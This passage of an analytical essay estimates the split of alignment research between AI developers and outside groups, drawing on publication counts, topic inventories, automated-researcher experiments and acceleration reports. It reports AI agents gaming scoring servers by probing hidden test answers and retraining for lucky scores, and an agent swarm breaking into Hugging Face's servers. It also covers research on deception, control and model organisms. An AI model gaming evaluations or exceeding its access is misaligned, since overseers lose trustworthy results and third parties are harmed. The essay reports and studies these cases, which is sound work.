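[*p* / (1 − *h*)] / [*p* / (1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*) / (1 − *u*)]

With *p* at 10%, roughly the developers' maximum at the three conferences, the formula gives these shares:

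| Developers hold back | Outsiders hold back nothing | Outsiders hold back a quarter | Outsiders hold back half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Half | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| Two thirds | 25% | 20% | 14% |
| Nine tenths | 53% | 45% | 36% |

If outsiders published everything, developers would have to be withholding eight ninths (89%) of their work to account for half of all alignment research. Developers' share of the total rises faster as the fraction they withhold grows. Going from withholding nothing to withholding half adds eight percentage points to their share, while going from two thirds to nine tenths adds 28.

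Outsiders also hold work back. MIRI stopped publishing most of its research years ago, and many student projects and rejected papers never appear. Start-ups also do research for clients. Goodfire's assessment at OpenAI, for example, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. If developers and outsiders hold back the same fraction of their work, published research shows the correct split between them, however large that fraction is.

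The effect of unpublished work also depends on developers' share of published papers. Under lead attribution, that share is at most about 5.5%, so even if developers withheld nine tenths of their papers, counting the withheld papers would raise it only to 37%.

Headcounts offer a rough check on which row is realistic. If 15% to 30% of alignment researchers work at developers, and each does as much research as an outsider, developers do 15% to 30% of the research. To publish only 10% of the papers, they would have to hold back 37% to 74% of their work, assuming that outsiders publish everything. Holding back 90% would imply that the average inside researcher does 2.6 to 6.3 times as much research as the average outsider. More computing power might explain a ratio of 2.6, but 6.3 is hard to believe.

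The Census study by Akcigit and colleagues suggests a similar range. AI researchers who moved to industry published 65% fewer papers a year. If they did as much research as before but published less of it, a 10% share of papers would correspond to a 24% share of research. Many of them probably moved to product work, so the 65% figure is more likely to overstate the hidden research than understate it. A true share of 15% to 30% therefore seems more likely than one above half, unless ordinary work on production models counts as alignment research.

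### Evidence that would fix the fraction

A developer could resolve most of the uncertainty about its unpublished alignment research by publishing how many alignment papers its staff submit for approval each year and how many it approves, delays or refuses. A company that requires approval presumably has these records, and yearly totals would reveal nothing about the papers' contents. The records would not include projects that nobody tried to write up, so the company would also need a list of finished alignment projects, including the failures.

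Embedded assessors could check such a list. With a random sample of 100 finished projects, they could estimate the share published to within about nine or ten percentage points, enough to tell whether a developer publishes half of its projects or nine tenths. They would also have to record why each unpublished project stayed internal. None of the announced assessments at OpenAI aims to do this, but it would require far less access than testing whether a model is trying to deceive its developer.

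An easier way to estimate how much research goes unpublished would be to ask former employees how many of their projects became public, without asking them to describe the rest. People who left over disagreements about publication might be more willing to answer, so a survey would also need to include people who left for other reasons.

Unpublished research is easier to measure outside developers, because funders know which projects they paid for. UK AISI, for example, could follow its first 60 alignment grants and report how many led to a public result within two years. Without a similar figure for outside research, even a precise figure for developers would give only an upper limit on developers' share of alignment research, because unpublished outside work would be left out of the total.

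## Which problems each side works on

Developers and outside researchers seem to study different mixes of problems, though the evidence on topics is older and thinner than the evidence on total papers. If so, a single percentage for the developers' share averages topics where they do nearly all the work with topics where they do almost none.

### What developers published from 2022 to 2024

The most detailed inventory comes from Delaney and colleagues, who sorted the 80 safety papers they found into 11 areas. They took papers from the three developers' websites, plus preprints whose first author listed one of the developers as an affiliation, and put each paper in the area that fitted best. The last column shows how they expected developers' work to change over the next few years.

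| Area | Papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | Share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's deep learning) | 2 | 3% | Continued neglect |
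| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave) | 1 | 1% | Continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Continued neglect |
| Control | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

Outside researchers also publish little on some of the topics that developers appear to neglect. In the 2026 count of three machine learning conferences, five of 2,328 safety papers were about model organisms and nine were about control. One developer paper in 80 is a higher rate than five in 2,328, but one paper is too few to support a conclusion.

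The larger topics allow a better comparison. Interpretability made up 28% of the conference papers, close to the developers' 24%. Alignment training and scalable oversight, which together roughly match the human feedback category, made up 27%, compared with 39% for developers. The conference papers are mostly from 2025 and 2026, so changes in the field may explain some of that gap.

The mix of topics in safety research has changed a lot since 2020. By Silva's count, interpretability fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Over the same period, the combined share for robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%, as researchers turned to attacking and protecting chatbots. Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. However, the 2020 percentages are consistent with a total of only 34 papers, six of them on agent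 foundations, so that topic's decline is less dramatic than it sounds.

Developers' papers on robustness, evaluations and unlearning make up 26% of the 80, compared with Silva's 60% for roughly similar topics. The gap may reflect secrecy, different interests and the different years covered. Delaney and colleagues thought secrecy especially likely for robustness research.

The inventory has other weaknesses. A coding error left the first version with only 61 papers. The corrected version still gives Anthropic 12 of "17" interpretability papers, although its own total is 19. One reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research found that the search had missed about half of it. Delaney and colleagues accepted that their method missed papers that lacked the right keywords in their titles and weren't linked from the company's website. Anthropic's apparent dominance of interpretability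 therefore partly reflects how the two companies post their work.

The zero for multi-agent safety has a similar cause. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate, but it didn't meet the search rules. Some developers' leaders were also interested in the subject. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Allan Dafoe sat on the board of a nonprofit that funds it.

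Most of the developers' papers are on established topics. In February 2022, Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of CSET examined clusters of related papers in three areas of AI safety: robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which means working out from people's behaviour or judgements what an AI should aim for. If human feedback counts as reward learning, 60 of the developers' 80 papers fall into those three areas.

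Outside research covers a wider range of problems. The notable clusters ETO found in papers from 2017 to 2022 included data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Fairness and gender bias fall outside Delaney and colleagues' 11 areas, which cover only large-scale risks from accidents and misuse.

### Three incentives

Because developers don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research. They considered three incentives:

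- **Reputation.** Human feedback makes a chatbot less likely to insult its users, which spares the company embarrassment. Interpretability is less visible to customers, but it impresses the engineers a company wants to hire.
- **Regulation.** A company that understands its models can comply more easily with rules requiring explainable decisions. It may also worry that progress on interpretability would bring such rules sooner.
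- **Usefulness.** Models trained on human feedback are much more helpful. Research that stops a model from seeking power could make it worse at long, complicated tasks, and so less valuable.

All three incentives favour research on human feedback, at least on the versions that already work. The benefits of more speculative methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, are further away.

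Companies have three reasons to avoid research on model organisms, such as models deliberately built to be deceptive. News that a company had built one could alarm people. The results could encourage regulation or, if a product later caused harm, help a court find the company negligent by showing that it knew of the danger. And the models are simpler than the company's best ones, so the company learns little from them about improving its products.

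The forecast that developers would keep neglecting multi-agent safety and safety by design rests on a separate argument for each. When systems from several companies interact badly, it is hard to say which company is to blame, so none of them has a strong reason to prevent it. Safety by design would mean replacing deep learning with a kind of system that researchers could prove safe, or at least check more easily. That is a long-term bet, and no well-developed alternative to deep learning exists.

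Delaney and colleagues wanted funders to use this analysis to avoid paying for research that developers would do anyway. Their discussion of safety evaluations shows an exception. Companies have good reasons to develop evaluations, but they also have a reason to make them easy to pass. An outside evaluator that wants more work from the same company may be lenient too. Governments and foundations should therefore consider funding evaluations regardless of how much evaluation work developers do themselves.

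Delaney and colleagues left out one influence, the beliefs of founders and employees. All three companies began with concern about AI risk as an important motive, but the researchers couldn't tell which topics this would favour, and they expected commercial pressure to grow.

### How the forecast has held up

Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2025 and 2026, so the forecast can't be properly checked. Individual pieces of research allow a partial check, and the results are mixed.

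Work on honesty is the clearest success. Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI describe training models to write "confessions", which are second answers produced after a task and rewarded only for being honest about what the model did. Confessing does not reduce any reward the model gained by cheating on the task. The researchers also expect the truth to be easier to produce than an elaborate lie. Delaney and colleagues had warned that companies might keep such work private because it makes products better, but OpenAI published this work on its alignment blog.

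Outside researchers also study honesty, using models they can download rather than a developer's private ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, tests a method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception during training. The experiments cover models from 0.6 billion to 405 billion parameters. Lies are easier to detect in larger models, but these models can also learn the blind spots of the people who label their answers, so it wasn't obvious that the method would keep working as models grew.

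The forecast was least accurate on model organisms. The 2025 study of secret-keeping models by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had seven authors, five of whom worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues had said that Anthropic might continue this work because its researchers had pioneered the approach, but they hadn't made the same exception for Google DeepMind. They credited preprints by first author, so a repeat of their count could have missed this paper, which came from a fellowship.

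I suspect the analysis went wrong here because it left out employees' beliefs. Researchers who worry about deceptive AI want examples to study, regardless of how those examples affect the company's image.

The forecast that developers would neglect multi-agent safety looked right at first. Strauss and colleagues found almost no company research on the safety of agents up to March 2025, even as companies rushed to build them. But the argument that blame is hard to assign between companies no longer holds in every case. The swarm that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 consisted entirely of OpenAI's agents, so it was clear which company was responsible. A developer that runs large teams of its own agents has a direct reason to study how they behave together. Some of the work on this case was still done outside the developer, because METR investigated the break-in.

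Control research depended on people outside the developers. Delaney and colleagues thought developers would take it up if outside researchers showed that it was promising. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), lists a 2025 safety case based on control from Redwood Research and UK AISI. The first author of that safety case, Tomek Korbak, later worked at OpenAI. By late 2026 OpenAI was also letting Apollo Research study whether its models undermine the controls on them. Both examples seem to fit the prediction that control research would reach developers from outside, but neither shows how much of it OpenAI's own staff do.

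Research on safety by design is still done mostly outside frontier developers, as predicted, at nonprofits such as LawZero and Resolution. The British government's research agency ARIA had already committed £59 million to AI with mathematical safety guarantees when Delaney and colleagues were writing.

### Problems that appear after release

Delaney and colleagues excluded research on systems already in use, but Strauss and colleagues included it and found little from either companies or universities. They searched all generative AI papers from their eleven institutions for words connected with eight risks and settings, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "persuasive". About 4% of the companies' papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of the universities' papers (217 of 3,578) matched.

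| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 13% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| Effects on behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 27% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 24% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 32% |
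| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 40% |

The five companies, which include Meta and Microsoft, wrote 30% of the papers in this comparison but only 24% of those on the eight topics. That second share falls to about 19% when papers on accuracy are excluded. Work on accuracy improves products more directly than work on the other topics, so the pattern fits the companies' incentive to do useful research.

These percentages are shares of all generative AI research, not just safety research. A keyword match doesn't mean a paper studies a risk, since a paper about a model that summarises financial reports could match without mentioning any danger. Strauss and colleagues classed only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones as safety research. The search also missed medical papers that used "patient" but none of the chosen keywords. I would trust the difference between topics more than the totals.

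The shortage of research on behaviour is easier to confirm because the numbers are so small. Strauss and colleagues found 22 papers on it, none of which dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Only four papers in their collection covered moderation and filtering, which companies use every day to block harmful content.

Companies have the best data on these problems, since they can see how millions of people use their products. They also have the most to lose from publishing it, because evidence of harm can be used in a lawsuit. Universities have less reason to withhold findings but usually can't get the data. The larger university share therefore doesn't mean that outsiders are studying these problems adequately. Strauss and colleagues argue that to do so, outsiders would need regular access to records from systems in use, along with legal protection for the companies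 that share them and the researchers who use them.

### Who works on superintelligence

The sharpest disagreement about topics concerns AI that doesn't exist yet. On 12 June 2026, Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, an online post, declared that almost nobody was working on alignment. They meant research aimed directly at making superintelligent AI, systems far more capable than people, share human values or follow human instructions. They listed the people they knew of:

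- the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is pursuing an idea of Paul Christiano's;
- "probably" Sequent, the nonprofit now called Resolution;
- parts of Google DeepMind, for agent foundations and some work on debate;
- scattered people at universities or working independently.

According to *PSA*, by Nguyen and Barnett, most of the safety community works on problems other than superintelligent alignment, such as capability tests, risk assessments, control, policy and demonstrations of misbehaviour. Nguyen and Barnett didn't call this a mistake, and noted that neither of them worked on alignment. Their list of those who did ended with two question marks and didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. They later called the original title unnecessarily provocative and changed it to say that almost nobody was working on superintelligent alignment "directly".

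*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from March 2023, had already made a similar complaint when OpenAI's team for overseeing more capable models had about seven people. OpenAI announced Superalignment four months later.

In the most substantial reply in 2026, a commenter estimated that "probably a few hundred people" were doing direct alignment work, including research on supervising capable models, how training generalises to new situations, interpretability and testing models for bad behaviour. The commenter agreed that far more money and effort had gone into gradual improvements than into methods that would work at any level of capability. Many researchers hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and then use those to align their successors.

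Whether the gradual work should count depends on whether its lessons will apply to more capable models. One commenter summarised the objection that methods that work today may work only because today's models are weak, and that people trying to fix current products will naturally choose such methods. Other critics added that nobody can test a method on a superintelligence without first building one, which could be fatal if the method fails.

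Defenders of gradual work replied that engineering often comes before theory. Steam engines, for example, ran for about a century before thermodynamics explained them. A critic answered that humanity could survive earlier engineers' mistakes, such as an explosion at Alfred Nobel's laboratory that killed five people. The critic's point seems stronger to me for the final step, but it doesn't show that work on current models is useless for the steps before it.

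Other replies criticized how Nguyen and Barnett decided which research to count. One commenter asked why ARC's research, an ambitious form of interpretability, counted when interpretability research on today's models did not. Another noted that debate doesn't work at every level of capability either, so a strict standard should exclude Google DeepMind's work on it. A commenter also wrote that people who make a developer's current models more honest learn about scalable oversight too, but often don't publish their findings.

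Readers also named people the list had missed. Most were at outside groups, including CORAL, Geodesic Research, AE Studio and Softmax, but one reader mentioned teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. Another reader questioned how much outsiders could still contribute, because the companies had grown so much, shared so little and controlled access to the largest models.

The split depends heavily on which standard is used. Under the strict one, the only work at the developers that clearly counts is Google DeepMind's agent foundations research. Under the looser one, many of their safety staff would count. If "a few hundred" means 300 and includes all of the estimated 85 to 170 safety researchers at the three developers, the developers' share would be 28% to 57%. The commenter gave no such breakdown, and the upper figure is generous because some of those researchers work on misuse or other safety problems.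 I think the strict standard is useful to a funder looking for neglected theory, but too narrow for measuring alignment research as a whole.

### The developers' share by topic

The developers' share of alignment research is smallest in theoretical work. Too few conference papers exist to measure this share, and much theoretical work appears only online, but most of the known groups are outside the developers. If Resolution reaches 40 staff, the bottom of its target range, Google DeepMind would need ten theorists to make up 20% of the two groups combined. Including ARC and the independent researchers would lower that percentage.

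If the 232 conference papers with a developer author had the same mix of topics as Delaney and colleagues' 80, about 55 of them would be on interpretability, or 8% of the 657 conference papers on the subject. If the inventory missed half of the interpretability papers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the share rises to about 11%. The true figure is probably higher still, because Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website. By the same rough method, the developers' share of papers on alignment training and scalable oversight is about 14%.

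Developers do nearly all the research that involves changing how their current products are trained, because outsiders can't retrain Claude or ChatGPT. If all of their post-training work counts as alignment research, developers could employ a majority of the field. But outside researchers publish most of the work on how those products affect patients, investors or lonely teenagers. Companies wrote about a quarter of the papers that Strauss and colleagues found on such topics, even though the comparison included Meta and Microsoft and only six universities.

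## What AI agents already do in alignment research, inside and outside

AI agents can now run some alignment experiments from start to finish. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, but most of that work used small open-weight models and cost little enough for an outside group to repeat. How agents affect the split between inside and outside research depends on which kinds of work they can do.

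Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the work like this:

- Empirical research designs and runs experiments, for example to find out which training method makes a model more honest on a given test.
- Conceptual research works out what alignment should mean, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
- Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

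Cotton-Barratt considers empirical research the most obvious fit for today's agents. It needs nearly the same skills as capabilities research, which developers are automating anyway. Conceptual research is harder to automate because agents have no reliable way to tell whether they have made progress. Designing a benchmark counts as conceptual research here, even though the people who run the experiments usually do it.

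### Nine agents and one open problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of AI agents the open problem of weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, using judgements that contain mistakes. Researchers imitate this by having a weak model label examples and training a stronger model on those labels. They want the strong model to do as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

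The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. If it reaches 65% with the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.25.

The experiment went like this:

1. The researchers chose two open-weight Qwen models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and built three tasks. The models had to judge which of two chat answers people prefer, whether a maths solution is right, and whether a piece of code is right.
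2. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23.
3. They then started nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, a shared forum for findings, shared storage for code, and access to a server that scored its predictions. Each also got a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data.
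4. The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models, analysed the results and read one another's findings. The researchers set no fixed procedure, because in earlier trials a fixed procedure had made the agents do worse.
5. Within five days, and after 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The whole run cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

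The comparison favored the agents. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from picking whatever happened to do well on that test.

Results on other data are therefore more informative. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the human result. Another leading method scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse.

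The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system that trains Anthropic's products. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's predictions, and corrects the labels before training. Performance improved by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The result may therefore not show how well the method that scored 0.97 would work.

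### What people still had to do

The agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One found that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also recovered hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

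People caught and disqualified these entries. People had also chosen the problem, picked a score that an agent could pursue, and cleaned the data to remove obvious shortcuts. Even the vague starting points helped, because without them the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score, well short of 0.97. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the agents did most of the empirical research and people did the conceptual part.

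Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. That seems right for problems with a clear score. But they chose this problem partly because it has one, and Anthropic says most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat.

### Repairing known failures

In August 2026 a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), tested agents on a more practical task. For each of ten known failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train the failure out of a small open-weight model. The failures included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

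The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The researchers held back another benchmark to test whether the improvement carried over. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method outscored the untrained model on that benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better than the researchers' ideas on all seven. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts.

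A second comparison avoids that problem. The researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and both groups did about equally well. When good benchmarks exist, a researcher's starting idea may add little. But the agents in both groups had first read a survey of published research, so they all had human ideas to draw on. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing agreement with mistaken users followed an approach from a 2023 paper.

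The repairs also lowered scores on a standard test of following instructions, which the headline results don't show. Scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but ten out of ten probably isn't. Each method had to pass a check on the model's general abilities, but that check could miss a drop of around 11 percentage points. Many researchers count following instructions as part of alignment, so the agents may have partly replaced one alignment problem with another.

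The agents cheated less than in the earlier experiment, or at least the monitors caught less of it. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent trained the same model again to try to get a higher score by chance.

### Training a more capable Claude

Chen and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to direct work on a product. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some alignment-related training but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. Sonnet could write training data but couldn't invent new training methods.

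In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 datasets. The best contained about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agent was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so 65% probably overstates how well the agent did. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

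Some direct work was automated before agents existed. Cotton-Barratt counts training on AI feedback, which constitutional training uses, as automated direct work. An agent can now also decide what training data to make, test it and change its approach.

An outside group couldn't have run the Opus experiment, because that required an unreleased version of Claude and a way to train it. The agents' other experiments are much easier to repeat.

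### What outside researchers do with agents

Outside researchers have published some examples of smaller uses of AI. Goodfire's platform ran exploratory experiments, and AI helped with code and algebra in a MATS-supported paper. Resolution plans to use agents much more heavily.

Money isn't the main obstacle to going further. The $18,000 that Wen and colleagues spent is less than the $24,000 that MATS gives each fellow for computing over 12 weeks. In the follow-up, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960, so ten such runs would cost under $10,000. That excludes computing, but each attempt trained for only about half an hour on one graphics chip, so all 1,601 attempts took roughly 800 chip-hours, plus scoring time.

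Wen and colleagues also released their code and data, so another group could build on them. That group would still have to buy access to Claude or find another capable agent, and it would be limited to released models, while a developer's staff might have better ones. I doubt this difference is decisive for experiments on small open-weight models, but it matters more for research that only the strongest agents can do.

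Outside researchers also supply much of what developers' agents use. Chen and colleagues' agents tried to improve scores on public benchmarks, and universities and nonprofits working on their own produced nearly half of the public safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed. Surveying published papers also seemed to help the agents. In a run on agreement with mistaken users, they closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score without the survey, compared with 29.4% with it. The size of the effect is uncertain because the survey was removed in only one run.

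### Why conceptual research is harder to hand over

Neither experiment shows agents doing much conceptual research. AI models have proved major theorems, but software can check those proofs. Conceptual research is a different kind of problem because no program can check whether a definition of honesty is the one people should want, or whether a benchmark for deception will still work on a model that recognises it.

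Mistakes in the measure can also do harm. Cotton-Barratt describes a case where researchers understand how to train an aligned system better than they can measure whether it is aligned. Agents pursuing the best available score could then produce a worse result than people following their best guess about training. Chen and colleagues raise the related problem that a failure nobody has seen before has no benchmark, so their agents would have nothing to work on.

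Anthropic suggests that if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in many areas, researchers could use it to train agents to judge vaguer tasks, such as whether a research project is worth doing. The uneven results on coding and the failed test on Sonnet 4 suggest that no such method exists yet.

AI agents have so far done the least in conceptual research, where outside groups do the most work and, at least in theory, are strongest.

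### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

There is much more evidence on how AI speeds up AI research in general. The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

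METR's estimate of the speed-up is very uncertain. It relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's view that the lower figure may arise because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

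METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. The company told METR that the redacted details could help other developers move faster.

The acceleration in progress is clear when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, but the public record would also have hidden much of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had made one sudden jump and otherwise kept its old pace.

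### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

Models improve because developers use more computing power for training and find better methods. Suppose the two normally contribute equally and only the methods start to improve faster. For overall progress to double, methods have to improve three times as fast, since (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the output takes nine times the labour.

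Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the improvement in methods, which gives four to nine times for labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because easy discoveries run out faster when research speeds up, but calls this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of twelve times.

I don't put much weight on that agreement. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) warned that staff surveys like Anthropic's provide little evidence, partly because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. Answers also depend on the question. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) reported a median 3x gain in speed, but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work.

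In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) estimates from this increase that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

### Why Google DeepMind reported no speed-up

In October 2026, while METR was still at Anthropic, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

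Both reports could be right, since the companies have different models and may use their agents differently. Google DeepMind could also have made its researchers considerably more productive without a visible change in its index. If AI doubled its researchers' effective labour, then under Cotra's assumptions methods would improve about 1.4 (√2) times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic varies by far more than that depending on the analysis, so such a change could easily go undetected in a capability index.

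The companies may also explain similar results differently. METR had to judge how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI rather than other causes, and Google DeepMind had to make a similar judgement about Argon. Google DeepMind was assessing itself, while METR was an outside assessor but couldn't publish most of its evidence.

Google DeepMind's account has since become less clear. According to The News International, senior Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. This could reflect a real change since October, or he may have been speaking more loosely. OpenAI's study *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers how the company's staff use agents and spend their time, as well as code, experiments and a capability index. It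 describes the agents' performance as uneven.

None of these figures measures the speed of alignment research. Agents learn quickly from tests that give a clear answer in minutes, and such tests are more common in capabilities research than in alignment research. Chen and colleagues warn that some alignment failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each attempted fix would take longer to test. If progress at Anthropic doubled, its alignment research could therefore speed up by less than that.

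### Measuring the split

Neither the company reports nor the experiments with automated researchers measure how much automated alignment research is done inside AI developers and how much outside. Published papers would be a poor basis for an estimate, since authors don't always say how much of the work an agent did.

Agent-hours would be a better unit. Wen and colleagues report 800 for their experiment, and any group that pays for a model by use could estimate its own total. Developers would have to separate alignment from other work, as they would for an ordinary research budget. The count would also have to record which model each group used, because a stronger unreleased model might produce more in an hour than a public one.

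Fellowships would complicate this count too. Wen and colleagues did part of their research through the Anthropic Fellows programme, and Chen and colleagues did all of theirs there, though Chen's contact address is at New York University. Chen and colleagues' follow-up would probably count as inside Anthropic if papers were classified by who paid for the agents, but it would count as outside if they were classified by the first author's university.

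## Projecting the split when research output scales with inference compute

If AI agents did most alignment research, each side's output would depend less on how many researchers it employs and more on how much inference compute (computing power for running trained models) it can use. Frontier developers have far more inference compute than outside researchers, so their share of alignment research could rise even if nobody changed jobs. A simple formula can illustrate by how much, though nobody has measured most of its inputs.

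### The formula

Suppose that

*R* = *H*ᵃ × *K*¹⁻ᵃ

- *R* is the developers' output of alignment research divided by everyone else's. The inside share is *R* / (1 + *R*), so an *R* of 1 means half and an *R* of 3 means 75%.
- *H* is the number of alignment researchers at the developers divided by the number outside.
- *K* is the developers' inference compute for alignment divided by the outsiders', multiplied by the advantage of having a better model. If developers spend 20 times as much compute and their models get twice as much done with it, *K* is 40.
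- *a* is the weight of human labour, between 0 and 1. At 1 only people matter, and at 0 only compute does.

Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas. Raising *H* by 1% raises *R* by about *a*%, and raising *K* by 1% raises it by about (1 − *a*)%. The formula assumes that *a* is the same inside and outside frontier developers.

If *H* = 0.7, *K* = 40 and *a* = 0.5, then *R* is the square root of 0.7 (0.84) times the square root of 40 (6.3), or 5.3. The inside share is *R* / (1 + *R*), which is 5.3 / 6.3, or 84%. An *H* of 0.7 means that developers employ 41% of alignment researchers, which is about the highest of the available headcounts. The last column uses 25%, which is closer to the middle of the likely range and makes *H* 0.33.

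| Weight of human labour (*a*) | *R* with *H* = 0.7 | Inside share with *H* = 0.7 | Inside share with *H* = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 41% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 84% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 17.8 | 95% | 94% |

The headcount matters a lot when people do the work but hardly at all when agents do. At *a* = 0.5, the two sides produce the same amount only if *H* × *K* = 1, so *K* must be about 1.4 with the higher headcount or 3 with the lower one. If *a* is 0.8 and *H* is 0.33, developers need a *K* of 81 to produce half the output.

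No study has measured *a* for alignment research. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic covers AI development in general, so it can't be used as a value for *a*. There is more evidence about *K*.

### How much computing power developers have

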